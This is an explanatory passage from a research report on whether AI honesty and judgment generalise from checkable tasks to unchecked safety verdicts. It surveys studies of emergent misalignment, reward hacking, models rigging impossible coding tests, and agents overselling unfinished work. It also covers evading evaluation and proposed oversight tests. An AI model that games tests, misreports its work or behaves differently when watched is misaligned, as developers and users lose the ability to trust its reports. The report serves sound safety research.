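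The agents also got plenty of criticism from a separate AI reviewer, which read their drafts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of running the different experiments they needed. An AI could fail in the same way on a safety verdict, by listing every weakness in its evidence without seeing which one undermines the conclusion.

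Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better, so these seem to be failures of skill. Some of the researchers think the agents lacked creativity or judgment, while others think the agents reasoned badly or became locked into an early view.

The sample of two papers is very small, and the experiment has other limits. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed one of them towards its overconfident negative result. A software fault also reset their sessions several times. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

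Kirgis and colleagues gave the data question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own agent software, to see whether the failures came from the model or the software around it. Sol made better use of real-world data but failed in most of the same ways. It used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the one it chose. The team plans further experiments with newer models.

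AI systems have occasionally written papers that passed blind peer review, including one of three that the company Sakana submitted to a workshop in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because conference reviewing is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

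Chen's and Kirgis's teams both used Claude Opus 4.8, so their results are the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two kinds of skill. Chen's agents beat experienced researchers' proposals when people had already defined success, while Kirgis's failed badly when they had to judge their own progress. The comparison isn't controlled, because the problems differed and Chen's agents could try a new method every hour or so. But the agents could do the engineering in both studies, and only Kirgis's also required good judgment about which experiments to run and what the results showed. The agents' engineering skill evidently didn't give them enough of that judgment.

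These findings are less of a problem for Leike's proposal in *Alignment is not solved* to let AI systems try many things and filter the results, because it does not depend on judgment carrying over. The agents in the two scored studies worked this way, using the score as the filter. The agents working on the NeurIPS questions had the time and money to try many more approaches but didn't, and filtering those approaches would have required judgment the agents lacked.

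Leike also expects people to follow the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment research is their own field. The reviewers of the two papers easily saw that the work was bad, which supports his view. But each had months of experience with the exact question, and the faults were not subtle.

### Judging arguments

A research project requires many skills at once, so some researchers have separately tested an AI's ability to tell a good argument from a bad one. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of short texts about AI safety, philosophy, politics and other subjects, and rated them by hand. They think people can often agree on the quality of an argument even when they disagree about the conclusion.

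One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique in the dataset objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The raters gave this critique almost no credit, because that premise only reports what somebody believes. A better critique attacks the second premise, since anyone who says all her beliefs are true already endorses her moral views. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 out of 1, in a fluent review that went through the rating criteria one by one.

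Cooper and colleagues tested whether each model ranked two critiques of the same text in the same order as the main rater, counting large mistakes more heavily. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Models that were more capable in general tended to do better. This is some evidence that judgment improves along with checkable skills, but it doesn't show that one causes the other, because newer models also differ in size and in how much human feedback they received.

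Comparing a model with itself is more informative. Many models can answer directly or "think" first by writing out their reasoning. Thinking made little difference in this test. Claude Opus 4.1 had an error of 0.086 with thinking and 0.090 without it, while Claude Sonnet 4 had an error of 0.112 with thinking and 0.098 without it. Both differences are within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train thinking mostly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that this training does not generalise to conceptual questions. Leike's team similarly guessed that its own fuzzy tasks don't benefit from extra reasoning.

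If the guess is right, it is evidence against carry-over. But OpenAI trained both GPT-5 and o3-pro, the models that did best on the test, to reason in this way, which fits the guess less well. Also, one person supplied most of the ratings, and nobody has published the same comparison on this kind of work for the much stronger models of 2026.

The group has since built a larger set of tests. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks into one score from 0 (random guessing) to 100.

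| Benchmark | What the AI does | What earns a high score | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against 560 texts | Agreement with expert ratings | 60% | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences on conceptual questions | Logical consistency | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory | Correct answers | 20% | About 100 |

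Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between the AI's ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Its ceiling is about 85 because the experts do not fully agree. The weighted average of the three ceilings gives the whole index a ceiling of about 91. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimated that models would start to reach the LMCA ceiling within about a year.

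Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the decision theory questions, which have definite answers. The best models were still well below the ceiling on consistency and on rating arguments, where the only answer key is the experts' opinions. An AI fails a consistency test if, for example, one copy of it gives a statement a lower probability than another copy gives to the same statement combined with a further claim. People can check this without knowing whether the statement is true, but a perfectly consistent AI could still be wrong.

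Cooper and colleagues see the same pattern elsewhere. They quote a 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. The report found that agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts", but it also describes anecdotes of agents doing exceptionally well on problems where it is easy to verify progress and try many approaches.

Even a top score on LMCA would leave much of a safety verdict untested. It would show that an AI rates arguments much as these experts do, and one researcher rated nearly all of the arguments. The AI also only has to assess arguments it is given. Whoever writes a safety verdict has to notice the arguments nobody raised, which is the problem Wentworth had when he asked language models about his theories. Cooper and colleagues hope to add a measure of how well models produce arguments.

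Developers can also train this skill directly instead of relying on it to carry over. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model that improved at rating critiques after further training. Most of the improvement was in spotting poor critiques, many of them written by AI. That would help with filtering a large volume of weak work, but less with choosing between two strong arguments for opposite conclusions.

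### Training on work that people can grade

Reliable ratings may not exist for the hardest judgments, so developers would have to train an AI on people's imperfect ones. Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong methods will help. Researchers would develop the methods on problems with known answers, then use them to train an AI on fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. People would replace the weak teacher, and with luck the AI's judgment would become better than theirs.

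Whether this works probably depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve one research plan in five. If the mistakes are random, the AI has no pattern to learn from them, and it may pick up what the reviewers are generally looking for. But if reviewers wrongly approve every plan that promises many similar experiments, the AI can easily learn that pattern, and the training would reward it for doing so. Hard-to-supervise tasks are, by definition, the ones where people make systematic mistakes like this, and a small model's mistakes about chatbot replies may be a poor imitation of them.

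Developers could instead train an AI on an easier task that resembles the real one. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI meant to design experiments that show whether a model is honest. Developers can't readily grade its designs, but they can train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then run the tests to check its predictions. This training might teach the AI a good deal about why models behave as they do.

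But it would be learning how models behave in those tests. If the tests are a poor measure of honesty, the AI could become very good at predicting their results without getting better at designing experiments that reveal dishonesty. The developers would struggle to detect this, because they can't measure how well a skill carries over to a task they can't grade. Bowkis and colleagues suggest either understanding generalisation well enough to predict it or getting better at grading the real task.

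A reader who commented on *Alignment is not solved* argued that carry-over may weaken as AI systems improve. AI systems can now learn from people how checkable work relates to judgment, since mathematicians, for example, explain their proofs in words as well as writing them formally. Once AI systems go beyond what people have done, there will be fewer such examples, and training will depend more on people's opinions of the results. The steady rise in scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index shows no sign of weakening so far, but it is limited evidence about what happens beyond the human level, because the models still agree with the experts less than the experts agree with one another.

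## Do honesty and care carry over from checked work to unchecked work?

An AI skilled enough to write a sound safety verdict could still write a careless or misleading one. Its developers hope that if it is honest and careful in the work they check, it will also be honest and careful in the work they don't check. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on whether conduct carries over like this, but most have studied bad conduct, which is easier to produce on purpose.

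### A narrow fault that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant wrote code with a security flaw. The user had not asked for the flaw, and the assistant didn't mention it. After this training, the model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

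In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of open questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

Betley's team also trained models on two comparison sets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same flawed code but with users requesting it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither caused broad misalignment in the original tests, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. It seems to have mattered that the assistant slipped in the flaws unasked.

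This kind of spread would make checked work informative about unchecked work. A security scan could have found the flaws in the model's code, and anyone who then distrusted its medical advice would have been right.

Developers would not deliberately train a model on sabotaged code, but they can accidentally reward cheating. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in a realistic version of the trial-and-reward training the company uses for its products. Some of their models learned to cheat for reward, which is called reward hacking. The researchers then tested the models on chat questions, scenarios in which an AI acts on its own, and realistic sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The models that had learned to reward hack had also become misaligned in ways well beyond hacking.

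In the *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) experiments, models learned to reward hack in some training runs but not in others. Misalignment clearly rose around the time that hacking began, and it did not rise in the runs without hacking. That makes it less likely that the training as a whole caused the rise.

### The character that training selects

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation. A language model first learns to predict text, including novels, interviews and arguments on web forums. To predict what people in these texts will say next, the model has to represent their beliefs, aims and habits. The researchers call the resulting characters personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

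On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Somebody who hides security flaws in a stranger's program is probably malicious or incompetent, so training on such examples makes the Assistant more malicious or incompetent in general. Training on flawed code written for a teacher who asked for it would not have this effect, because that is just being helpful.

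This also explains why a remedy called inoculation prompting works. Developers say in the training prompts that the bad behaviour is allowed. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. In the Anthropic experiments it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and the company has begun using it to train Claude.

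If the same character writes the proofs and the safety memo, developers can learn about one from the other, and small dishonesties in checked work matter a great deal. Marks and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must keep its instructions confidential. Developers could train it to say that it doesn't know the instructions or that it can't share them. The researchers predict that training it to give the first reply, which is a lie, would make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

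The theory gives less reason to expect honesty to carry over from ordinary good work. A valid proof is poor evidence that its author is honest, so rewarding valid proofs should teach the Assistant little about honesty. Training on an example in which the Assistant admits that it could not prove the theorem should teach it more.

Some evidence for the theory comes from the models' internals. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and others, who compared GPT-4o with versions of it that had emergent misalignment. They found a feature that was more active in the misaligned versions and that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the model's original training text. Misbehaviour rose when they strengthened this feature and fell when they weakened it. This suggests that the extra training drew on an unpleasant character the model could already represent.

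Good conduct can spread too, at least from descriptions. When Tice and colleagues added more accounts of AI systems behaving well to a model's pretraining text, the finished assistant behaved better, and when they added accounts of AI systems behaving badly, it behaved worse. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher proposes building on effects like this. Developers would first teach a model about the whole character they want, then train it on the traits that are easiest to oversee, in the hope that it also acquires those that are harder to oversee. An earlier experiment used a similar method to instill a bad character. Researchers gave a model documents about an AI that panders to the automated graders used in training, then trained it on some of the habits the documents described, and it picked up the others as well.

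The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* did not work as well. They were supposed to convince a model that an aligned AI can reward hack, so that hacking would not change the rest of its conduct. The model adopted the belief and expressed it far more often than the original model did, even when an opponent argued against it. But the belief did not protect the model from emergent misalignment. So developers cannot assume that what an AI believes, or says it believes, about its own conduct will determine how that conduct spreads.

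Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their theory is. The extremes are that everything the AI does comes from the Assistant's character, or that the underlying network has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. In between, they consider that training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters according to what has earned reward. Their example is an AI that looks for whichever character keeps a user engaged. An AI could also have a careful character for tasks with tests and a smoother one for documents that people only read and rate, which would make it the uneven author described in the probability argument.

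The researchers think that much more trial-and-reward training could make the theory less accurate, because a model would have more chance to learn behaviour that doesn't come from any character. They had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when companies expanded this training considerably.

### Good behaviour that stays in one place

MacDiarmid's team also tried to repair their reward-hacking models with ordinary safety training, which rewards the answers people prefer. The training used chat-like prompts, and afterwards the misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests. But up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, where the AI works through a task in many steps using tools. A company that tested the models only by chatting with them would have concluded that the training had worked.

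Dubiński and colleagues wanted to know how often repairs fail in this way. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were normal. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions and did as well as the original on a truthfulness benchmark. But when someone wrote that they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none when the same message mentioned a road trip instead.

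They also went back to the insecure code, this time either mixing it with ordinary helpful chats or training on the code first and the chats afterwards. They then asked the same open questions in two ways, once normally and once with an instruction to write the answer inside Python code. The table shows their results beside the original ones from Betley's team, who used somewhat different coding cues.

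| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions with a coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only (Betley's team) | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chats | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chats | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chats | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Close to zero | 0.41% |

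A small share of good examples was enough to fix the answers to ordinary questions, but much of the bad conduct remained when the coding cue was present. It was as broad as before and included harmful advice and deception on subjects unrelated to code. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training shifts a model's behaviour everywhere and also ties some behaviour to features of the training examples, such as their subject or format. In their account, repairs mostly reverse the general shift.

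Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that described it as a malicious, evil assistant. The model then behaved well on ordinary questions, but some harmless instructions brought the misalignment back, including one that described it as a direct, honest assistant. The effect was weaker when the training was more like Anthropic's. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then repeated the training instruction in a test. The model gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of the open questions if it had learned from another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped.

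These small experiments used models that are now old, and most trained a model to copy fixed examples, which is not how companies do most of their trial-and-reward training. The Anthropic result is closer to real practice and agrees with them. Together they make it more plausible that an AI could be honest in one setting and dishonest in another without any plan to deceive, just by learning different habits from training examples that look different. Proofs and coding tasks with tests look very different from safety memos.

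### Overselling work that is hard to check

Redwood Research's plan for deferring to AIs requires the AIs to work hard on confusing tasks that nobody can check. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that plan, reported in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that the AIs he used often did not do this. He says the AIs, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult, or hard to check with a program.

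For example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it while it ran. The model wrote a sensible plan and added new versions of most of the program's functions, but it left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its summary, the model presented leaving the old functions in use as a way to keep older code working. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the restructuring, it said it hadn't.

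Another time, AIs built a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the result of one of the steps. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample and didn't mention any fault. He then asked whether there were any issues, and it pointed out the fault immediately.

AI reviewers helped, but another AI's write-up sometimes misled them, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them which kind of cheating to look for. On tasks that were mostly writing or conceptual thinking, he found the AIs barely seemed to try.

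Greenblatt thinks most of this comes from how graders score hard-to-check tasks during training. Suppose a task has five parts and the AI will probably fail at one of them. A grader will mark it down if it tries and visibly fails, but may not notice if it leaves the part out and writes a confident summary of the other four. Over many tasks, training would teach the AI to skip the hard part without saying so. He doubts that the models plan this, and thinks they have picked up habits that make work look successful, along with something like motivated reasoning.

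His account fits Bowkis and colleagues' explanation for errors that get past reviewers, but it is one expert's impression from using the models. The tasks where he saw the worst behaviour were also very hard, and some ran for a long time without supervision, so he could not separate the effect of poor checking from that of difficulty. He also says it is often unclear whether a model was misleading him or had made a mistake. Some of the worst cheating he describes was on a task with a numerical score to improve, so measurement did not prevent it.

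The Anthropic researcher who wrote the essay on alignment as an unsolved problem is more positive about current models and thinks most of them are pretty well aligned, although the essay is mostly about why future ones might not be. Greenblatt says that Anthropic's published descriptions of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would also have led him to expect better behaviour than he has seen. He attributes the gap partly to his unusual way of using the models, and partly to the company having tuned them to its own measurements and its staff's experience. If he is right about the tuning, the disagreement is itself an example of models behaving better where people measure their behaviour.

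He gave about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and no program can help with checking, a category that includes safety verdicts.

### Coding tasks with no honest solution

Developers measure one kind of dishonesty by giving a model a coding task that it cannot complete honestly, such as one whose tests demand something no correct program could do. The honest response is to report that the task can't be done. If the model passes the tests instead, the task's designers can be fairly sure that it cheated.

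Bowkis and colleagues cite rates of 45% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for GPT-5.5, but these come from different tests. The 45% applies when nobody had told Opus 4.7 not to cheat. Anthropic also ran the tasks with an instruction against cheating, and *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* gives the company's figures for both conditions.

| Model | No instruction about cheating | Told not to cheat |
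|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Every number in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit Anthropic having run each model 40 times in each condition. If so, 45% and 37.5% differ by only three runs, and differences that small mean little. The fall from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is large enough to be real.

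Claude Mythos Preview cheated less often on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen when the prompt told it not to. Its rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on that model's system card. Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6% with the instruction. So the instruction does not reliably reduce cheating across models and tasks.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task 29% of the time. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that the rate for GPT-5.4, the previous model, was 7%. A model can cheat on a test and admit it, or fail without cheating and then claim success, so these rates can't show whether OpenAI's model or Anthropic's is more honest. But the rise from 7% to 29% shows that a newer, more capable model can be less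 honest than its predecessor.

The published evidence on models released since then is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 does when working on code. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports OpenAI's estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results, in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of Anthropic's system card for that model, reports that honesty improved quite a bit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, but this general judgment can't be compared with a cheating rate of 45%.

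The 0.25% rate is consistent with the much higher rates on impossible tasks. Most real coding tasks have an honest solution, so a model rarely has much to gain by cheating. Impossible tasks measure what a model does when honesty means admitting failure. They may therefore be a better guide to how a model would write the safety memo, since an honest author will sometimes have to report that the evidence does not support any verdict.

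The effect of the instruction is a reason for caution about the memo. Developers can tell a coding model not to rig the tests because they know what rigging a test looks like. Telling an AI to write an honest safety verdict would probably help too, but developers could not warn it specifically against a misleading argument they had not thought of.

### Does bad conduct spread more easily than good conduct?

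The experiments on emergent misalignment seem to show that conduct spreads, while the failed repairs and Greenblatt's experience seem to show that it depends on the setting. The original experiment helps reconcile these findings, because the model's bad conduct spread to ordinary questions (20% of the time) but was much more common on questions that resembled its training (65%).

Some results suggest that bad conduct spreads more easily than good conduct. Training on one kind of sabotage affected a model's answers on many subjects, while Anthropic's safety training on chats left most of the misalignment in some agentic tests unchanged. Dubiński and colleagues found misconduct that appeared in response to a trigger, even in models whose training data was only 5% insecure code.

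But their experiments also contain evidence that good conduct spreads. When only one example in ten was a helpful chat and the other nine were sabotaged code, the model still behaved almost perfectly on ordinary questions. Training on 10,000 helpful chats after the insecure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.41% even on questions with the coding cue. However, the models already behaved well at the start, so training on secure code could hardly make them behave visibly better. Experiments of this kind are therefore much better at detecting the spread of bad conduct than the spread of good conduct.

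The evidence better supports the conclusion that both kinds of conduct spread mainly to settings like the ones where the model learned them. Developers still need good conduct to reach every setting, because misbehavior in a few may be enough to cause harm, and one of those could be the writing of safety verdicts.

Developers can therefore draw firmer conclusions from bad conduct than from good. If an AI rigs a test, they have good reason to distrust its other work, as the probability argument also implied. If it behaves well on tasks with tests, they can expect it to behave well on similar tasks. A safety verdict is not very similar, because the AI reaches it after long independent work and people grade it by reading. Those are roughly the conditions under which Anthropic's safety training worked least well and Greenblatt saw the most overselling.

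The automated researchers are a partial exception. Some of them cheated on research with a score, while Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of misrepresented results in the two research papers that agents wrote without a score. Two papers don't count for much against Greenblatt's experience, but they are a reason not to assume that conduct is always worst in unchecked work.

All of this evidence comes from misconduct that people could recognise. The Anthropic essay points out that the misaligned characters seen so far have been easy to detect, partly because they wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning. A more capable model might hide them and so look good in both the chat tests and the agent tests. Models can also hold back effort without anyone noticing, and people would then mistake unwillingness for a lack of skill.

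The most direct evidence would come from measuring one model's honesty on matched tasks that differ only in whether people can check them. None of the studies above does this. Anthropic's comparison of chat and agentic tests on the same models comes closest, but the two kinds of test also differ in length, format and difficulty. The matched questions about road trips and fishing trips are a more careful comparison, but they vary the subject matter rather than how easily people can check the answers. Greenblatt compared tasks informally, and the easy-to-check tasks were often also the ordinary ones that developers train for.

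A matched study is hard to do because somebody has to know whether the AI was honest about work that people can't check. Greenblatt's questions to his models suggest a way to measure part of that honesty. People could record what a model volunteers about its work, then ask it directly whether anything is wrong, and count the faults it mentions only when asked. They could do this for both a proof and a safety memo without having to settle whether the memo is right. The method would miss any fault the model doesn't know about or denies when asked, so it could reveal a lack of candour but would be a poor measure of care.

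## What tests could show that trust carries over?

Counting the faults that an AI admits only when asked would measure its candour. A company that wants to rely on an AI's safety verdicts also needs evidence that the AI judges well and keeps trying when nobody can grade the result. In Redwood Research's post on deferring to AIs, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny propose several ways to get this evidence. They expect the tests to help improve a system but not to provide high assurance. They also expect the testing to be messy if a company has only a few months for it, because much of it depends on human labour and taste.

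These tests rely on two large assumptions, that other work has already ruled out scheming and that the AI doesn't behave differently when it notices it is being tested.

### Testing where people can find the answer

Developers could test the AI in a field where people can judge the work better than they can judge alignment research. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest string theory, because physicists have already done a lot of work on it. Developers would keep later results out of the training data, either by filtering them out or by using only text from before some date, then ask the model to advance the field on its own. They would assess how much real progress it made from a confused starting point and whether its choices along the way were reasonable.

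Greenblatt and Stastny think this would allow the most thorough testing, though it would be inconvenient to set up. It could mislead if a few later lecture notes slipped through the filter, because the AI would then remember what it seemed to discover. String theory resembles alignment research in that much of it has no experimental test, but physicists can still check its mathematics. Greenblatt and Stastny also expect an AI's aims to matter less for success in such a field than for good strategic decisions about safety, and historical examples are a poor way to test those decisions.

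The cost could be high. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, has considered a similar exercise as a test of whether AIs could sabotage a long project, but thought it would be extremely expensive. The AIs would try to make three years of progress in string theory, starting from what people knew in 2021.

Trial projects in alignment avoid the question of whether skill at physics carries over. Developers would start the AI on small projects that people can still review, and give it larger ones as it did well. They would measure the quality of the finished work and how many problems surfaced later. But reviewers become less reliable as the projects grow. Employers judge human recruits this way, and it works fairly well, partly because they know roughly how people vary. Developers have less experience of how AIs vary, and two versions of an AI may differ more in their habits than two people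 do.

The length of the real work need not rule out a useful trial. If an AI will work alone for some months after handoff, at fifty times human speed, a trial a fifth as long would cover several years' worth of human work, and its result would have to carry over to work only five times as long. Greenblatt and Stastny see reviewing the trial as the main difficulty. Checking a conceptual research project can take nearly as long as doing it, so people might need many months or even years to review the trial.

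One proposed test for conceptual work uses unpublished research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how advanced AI could lead to suffering on a vast scale, both have some. Developers could give an AI the questions and measure how much of the research it reproduces or improves on. The AI can't have memorised the answers, although it may have read other work by the same people that hints at them. A larger problem is that the answers are conceptual arguments that no test has settled. An AI that reaches MIRI's conclusions shows it can think like MIRI's researchers, who may be wrong. If it reaches different conclusions, it may have failed or may have noticed a mistake, and the people grading it would often be the ones who made that mistake.

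Forecasting has firmer answers because people eventually find out what happened. Greenblatt and Stastny imagine giving an AI with no forecasting training a huge amount of computing power and asking it to forecast as well as it can. A good AI would work out a method, perhaps training a copy of itself to forecast, and would combine many sources of evidence sensibly. Its score would reflect both its judgment and how hard it tried on an unfamiliar task.

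If developers had already rewarded the AI for accurate forecasts, a good score would mostly show that it had learned to forecast. It would be much weaker evidence about what the AI does on a task that nobody has rewarded. Forecasting questions also tend to be about events that happen often enough to score, and a company issues too few safety verdicts to score them the same way.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a variation closer to a safety verdict, in which agents predict sets of correlated events. A forecaster who treats ten related events as independent will be badly overconfident about how many will happen, and this can be checked against the outcomes. The executive in the earlier example made the same mistake when she ignored the assumption shared by the ten clean studies, but she had no outcomes to check her judgment against.

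Less demanding tests can catch some faults quickly. Developers can put an AI in a situation where it could easily get a high score by doing something they don't want, and see whether it does. The impossible coding tasks work roughly like this. Developers can also compare the AI's answers to open-ended questions with answers that people wrote, although an AI would lose marks for giving better answers than people. Greenblatt and Stastny would use such measures for everyday improvements and the more demanding tests for occasional checks.

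### How reliability falls as checking gets harder

People can grade all of these tests in some way, but not a safety verdict. Greenblatt and Stastny mainly propose creating smaller versions of this gap on purpose and studying how the AI behaves across them.

Developers can test whether trust carries over by deliberately overseeing an AI less well than they could. They train it with quick reviews of short tasks, even though they could carefully review longer ones. They then give it longer, harder tasks than any that people checked during training, and carefully review the results. They repeat this, improving the training oversight each time. Each round shows how far good behaviour extends past the hardest work that people checked during training.

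Ideally, the results could be plotted like the scaling laws that AI companies use to predict how much a model will improve with more computing power. The graph would show how reliable an AI is on tasks of a given length and difficulty of checking, depending on how long its training tasks were and how well they were overseen. Greenblatt and Stastny don't expect the measurements to be that clean, and think developers would have to rely partly on best guesses.

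This experiment and its numbers are invented. Developers plant one of twenty faults, such as flattering users or hiding failed work, in each of several hundred small models. An AI examines a model and reports which fault it has. The developers know the answer, but they sort the cases by how long an expert without the answer would need to check a report. They then train three copies of one AI, using grades from reviewers who don't know the answers. The reviewers have up to 1 hour per report for the first copy, 4 for the second and 16 for the third, and each copy trains only on cases that an expert could check within its limit. Finally, the developers test all three copies on the full range of cases. The table shows how often each copy names the right fault.

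| Longest review in training | Cases that take 1 hour to check | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 88% | 81% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 95% | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 95% | 94% | 93% | 86% |

Each copy does well on the kinds of cases that reviewers checked during its training. On cases that take longer to check, its performance drops 7 percentage points each time the checking time quadruples.

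Suppose an expert would need about 1,000 hours, or half a year, to check a real safety verdict, and the company can spend only 64 hours on each review when it trains its final AI. If the pattern holds, that AI will be right about 92% of the time on 64-hour cases, 85% on 256-hour cases and 78% on 1,024-hour cases. Few people would rely on an AI that gets more than one verdict in five wrong. The company would have to quadruple its review time to gain 6 points on the hardest cases, so it would do better to look for a training method that loses less accuracy each time the required checking time quadruples. If the loss were one point, the same AI would still be right 90% of the time on 1,024-hour cases. Greenblatt and Stastny likewise want a method whose results depend very little on the limits of the oversight.

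Small differences between methods would be hard to detect. With 200 cases in each cell of the table, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. A sample of that size is enough to notice a 7-point loss but not to tell a 1-point loss from a 3-point loss, and the difference between those smaller losses adds up over several steps.

The curve could also bend past the last measurement. In the hypothetical experiment, every model has a fault from a known list, but a real verdict has to cover faults that nobody planted and perhaps nobody has thought of. Results from the 64-hour cases might not show how the AI would handle such faults.

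Greenblatt and Stastny also consider why an AI might do well on the tests. If it has picked up habits that please hurried reviewers, its performance should drop visibly when developers restrict oversight in training. But an AI might instead work out what the best tests people could build would look like, and behave well on anything that might be one. Its performance would then stay steady and look reassuring at every level of oversight. For this case, they suggest looking at the AI's reasoning or deceiving it about the tests, in the extreme by building a fake world around it.

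Developers can also fool themselves by trying many training methods and keeping the one with the best scores. Greenblatt and Stastny propose choosing a method using weak oversight, grading it again with stronger oversight, and checking whether its score drops by more than ordinary grading mistakes would explain. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on a small scale, scoring their agents' best methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The methods still beat the untrained models.

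Existing experiments provide pieces of such a curve. Anthropic's safety training on chat-like prompts left up to 70% of the misalignment in place on agentic tests, which gives two points with a steep drop between them. In the weak-to-strong experiments, where the weak teacher stands in for limited human oversight, the agents' best method did much better on chat preferences than on code. Because the results depend strongly on the task, a company could not safely apply a curve from one kind of work to another.

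### Substitutes for a missing answer key

These experiments need tasks that are hard to supervise but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds.

Experts can easily grade some tasks that novices cannot. Suppose an AI reviews medical studies, and novices who can't spot a badly chosen comparison group reward it for convincing reviews. A statistician then grades the same reviews. If the AI has learned to please the novices, the statistician's marks will be lower than theirs, and the developers can measure the difference. Since the novices have the same trouble with medical studies that alignment researchers have with safety verdicts, developers can also test ways of helping the novices grade. This test works only in fields where experts are reliable. According to Kahneman and Klein, those are fields with good feedback, which alignment research mostly lacks.

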